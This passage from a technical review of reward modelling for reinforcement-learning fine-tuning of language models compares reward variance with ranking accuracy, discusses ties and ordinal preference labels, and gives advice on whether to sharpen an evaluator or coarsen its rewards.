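Cutting the variance to an eighth therefore doubles the minimum time. Even if a reward model ranks every response correctly, training can be arbitrarily slow when the model's scores for all the likely responses are nearly the same.

To test this, the researchers took ArmoRM's scores as true quality and made a copy with the same rankings but smaller gaps. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model separately with the copy and with each of five learned reward models, which ranked 59% to 66% of the policy's own responses correctly. The copy's rankings were perfectly accurate, but it raised true quality more slowly than less accurate models did. Its scores had a variance of 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the learned models. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, one learned model worked better than ArmoRM's original scores.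 With longer training, quality levelled off sooner under the learned models and could decline.

Across the copy and the five learned models, the rise in true quality after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The negative correlation is weak evidence about reward models in general, because it comes from only six models and one of them, the copy, was built solely to combine perfect accuracy with low variance.

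The objection applies differently to GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the group. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes in a proof that a higher score always brings a higher advantage in GRPO unless all the scores in the group are equal. Small gaps therefore slow training only a little, but a group of identical rewards has no effect on it. If a reward distinguishes only right from wrong and the policy is right 95% of the time, then with eight responses per prompt, about two thirds of the groups will be entirely correct and contribute nothing to training.

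Viswanathan and colleagues reply that reward variance helps only when the responses differ in quality, and does harm when they are equally good. If every answer in a group is correct, they would rather the policy learned nothing from the group than learned which answer the reward model happens to score highest.

The reply is stronger when the policy is better. In their idealised reward model, wrong answers score between −0.5 and 0.5 and right ones between 0.5 and 1.5. When half of the answers are right, quality contributes 0.25 to the variance and errors in the score contribute 0.083, a quarter of the total. When 95% are right, quality contributes only 0.048, so errors make up nearly two thirds. Clustering should therefore matter most late in training, which fits the hedging experiment, where the policies improved before they deteriorated. The experiment by Razin and colleagues doesn't separate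 the two sources of variance, but an average of variance and accuracy predicted the rise in quality better than either did alone, with a correlation of 0.94, as we would expect if the reply is right.

It also matters which responses share a reward. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified policy that mediocre responses can delay training for an arbitrarily long time. If they start out more common than the best responses, the policy first learns to produce more of them, and then improves slowly. In that case, giving mediocre responses a low reward can speed up learning, even though the reward is wrong. By this reasoning, a coarse reward may help if it groups mediocre responses with bad ones, but if it groups them with the best, it does not reward the policy for replacing mediocre responses with better ones. Errors in scoring responses below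 the policy's current average usually do little harm. A developer can therefore use wider groups at the bottom of the ranking than at the top, where accuracy matters most.

### Ties and strength of preference in the labels

Reward clustering removes small gaps between scores after a reward model has learned them, but developers can also record in the training labels which differences are small. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a tie counts as half a win for each response, so the loss for a tied pair is lowest when the two scores are equal. The researchers used a large reward model to simulate labels, then trained small reward models on them. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 76.7% with win-or-lose labels to 80.2% when the labels could include ties. Using five levels of preference raised it only slightly more,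 to 81.0%.

Ties can also replace a large share of the ordinary labels, so developers who discard tied pairs are wasting useful data. In another experiment with 32,768 pairs, accuracy stayed within 2 points when ties made up 25%, 50% or 75% of the data. With only ties, it fell to 44% for the Llama model, because a reward model can fit ties by giving every response the same score. Human ties may be less informative than these simulated ones, since a person can declare a tie out of haste or caution. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) also reports benefits from modelling ties, and calls for human-labelled datasets that include them.

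Liu, Pan and colleagues argue against the Rao-Kupper model for this purpose because it needs an extra parameter, and more of them for finer labels. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, largely answer this objection by learning the parameters from the data. Their annotators had marked preferences on a seven-level scale, from "significantly worse" through "about equal" to "significantly better". If s is the score of response A minus that of response B, the model is

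P(label at least k levels in A's favour) = σ(s − ζₖ)

where training fits each threshold ζₖ together with the scores. With only one level on each side of a tie and symmetric thresholds, this is the Rao-Kupper model. The more common methods set such numbers by hand. Meta's Llama 2 project, for example, tried requiring a score gap that was larger by 3 for a strong preference and by 0 for a negligible one.

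The learned thresholds cut errors on RewardBench from 433, with an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, to 282. The average score gap in the wrong direction fell from 3.8 to 0.5, which Afsharrad and colleagues present as much milder errors. Their method penalises large thresholds and so keeps the scores small, which means part of that fall may be a change of scale that GRPO would cancel. Fitting thresholds to a finished reward model worked less well than joint training, which predicted the strength of preference to within one level on 72.5% of the test pairs. The best attempt with a finished model did so on fewer than half, and passed half only when the researchers allowed larger errors.

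The reward models were still poor at finding errors, despite making better use of the labels. With symmetric thresholds, they scored between 50% and 54% on the programming tasks in RM-Bench, close to guessing. Their scores are also continuous, so two responses that annotators would call equal can get different rewards. However, the learned boundary of the "about equal" level could give developers a better basis for setting Δ for clustering than 13 handwritten prompts.

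When annotators haven't recorded how strong their preferences are, Kaufmann and colleagues infer the strength from response times or from how much annotators agree. They group similar comparisons, rank each group from strongest to weakest preference, and train the reward model to reproduce that order. This widens the reward gap between the two responses in some comparisons and narrows it in others. If a group has only one comparison, the method reduces to Bradley-Terry.

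*IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) drops the pairs with the weakest preferences before training an AI judge. This filter and a limit on length reduced a dataset of more than 40,000 pairs to about 21,000. Dropping weak preferences removes noisy labels, but it also removes examples that could teach the judge finer distinctions. Labelling those pairs as ties would at least teach the judge that the differences are small.

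### Choosing between a sharper evaluator and a coarser reward

The choice depends on whether small score gaps carry information and whether the differences behind them matter. A developer can find out by sampling pairs of the current policy's responses, sorting the pairs by score gap, and having experts judge those with small gaps. The experts mark pairs as equal where appropriate and note serious errors. The developer then counts how often the experts preferred the higher-scoring response among the pairs not marked equal.

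| Higher-scoring response is better | Serious errors among these pairs | Only equal or trivially different responses |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly more than half the time | Keep the small gaps and sharpen the evaluator | Coarsen if the policy exploits the gaps |
| About half the time | Sharpen the evaluator, and coarsen until that works | Coarsen |
| Clearly less than half the time | Correct the style bias, then test again | Correct the style bias or coarsen |

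About 150 unequal pairs are enough to distinguish 60% accuracy from guessing. A developer can use the same data to set the margin, Δ. For example, to reward only differences that the evaluator judges correctly at least 75% of the time, the developer can set Δ to the smallest gap at which the evaluator reaches that accuracy.

Treating close scores as ties fails when style affects the score more than quality does. In the Schrödinger's cat example from RM-Bench, the correct account scored 0.01 above the short wrong one and 0.18 below the longer wrong one. With a margin of 0.1, the correct account would tie with the short wrong one and still lose to the longer one. A margin of 0.2 would tie all three, which is safer, but the policy would then learn nothing about the physics unless the evaluator got better at telling correct accounts from wrong ones.

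To justify sharpening an evaluator, a developer needs to show, using a test with planted errors, that it now catches more of the serious errors without rejecting more sound answers. The rewards must also reflect that improvement.

A developer who coarsens rewards should check the effect on both equally good and unequal pairs of responses. Specificity should rise, meaning that more of the equally good pairs are scored as ties. The developer should also count how many pairs become ties when one response has a serious error, because the average over all unequal pairs can hide the loss of these most important distinctions. As training proceeds, the developer should track how many groups of responses get identical rewards. If experts still find real differences within those groups, the margin for scoring a tie is too wide.

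The final test of either remedy is to train policies with and without it and have a held-out evaluator score them. Each setting needs several runs, because one failed run out of three lowered a MATH average by 18 points.
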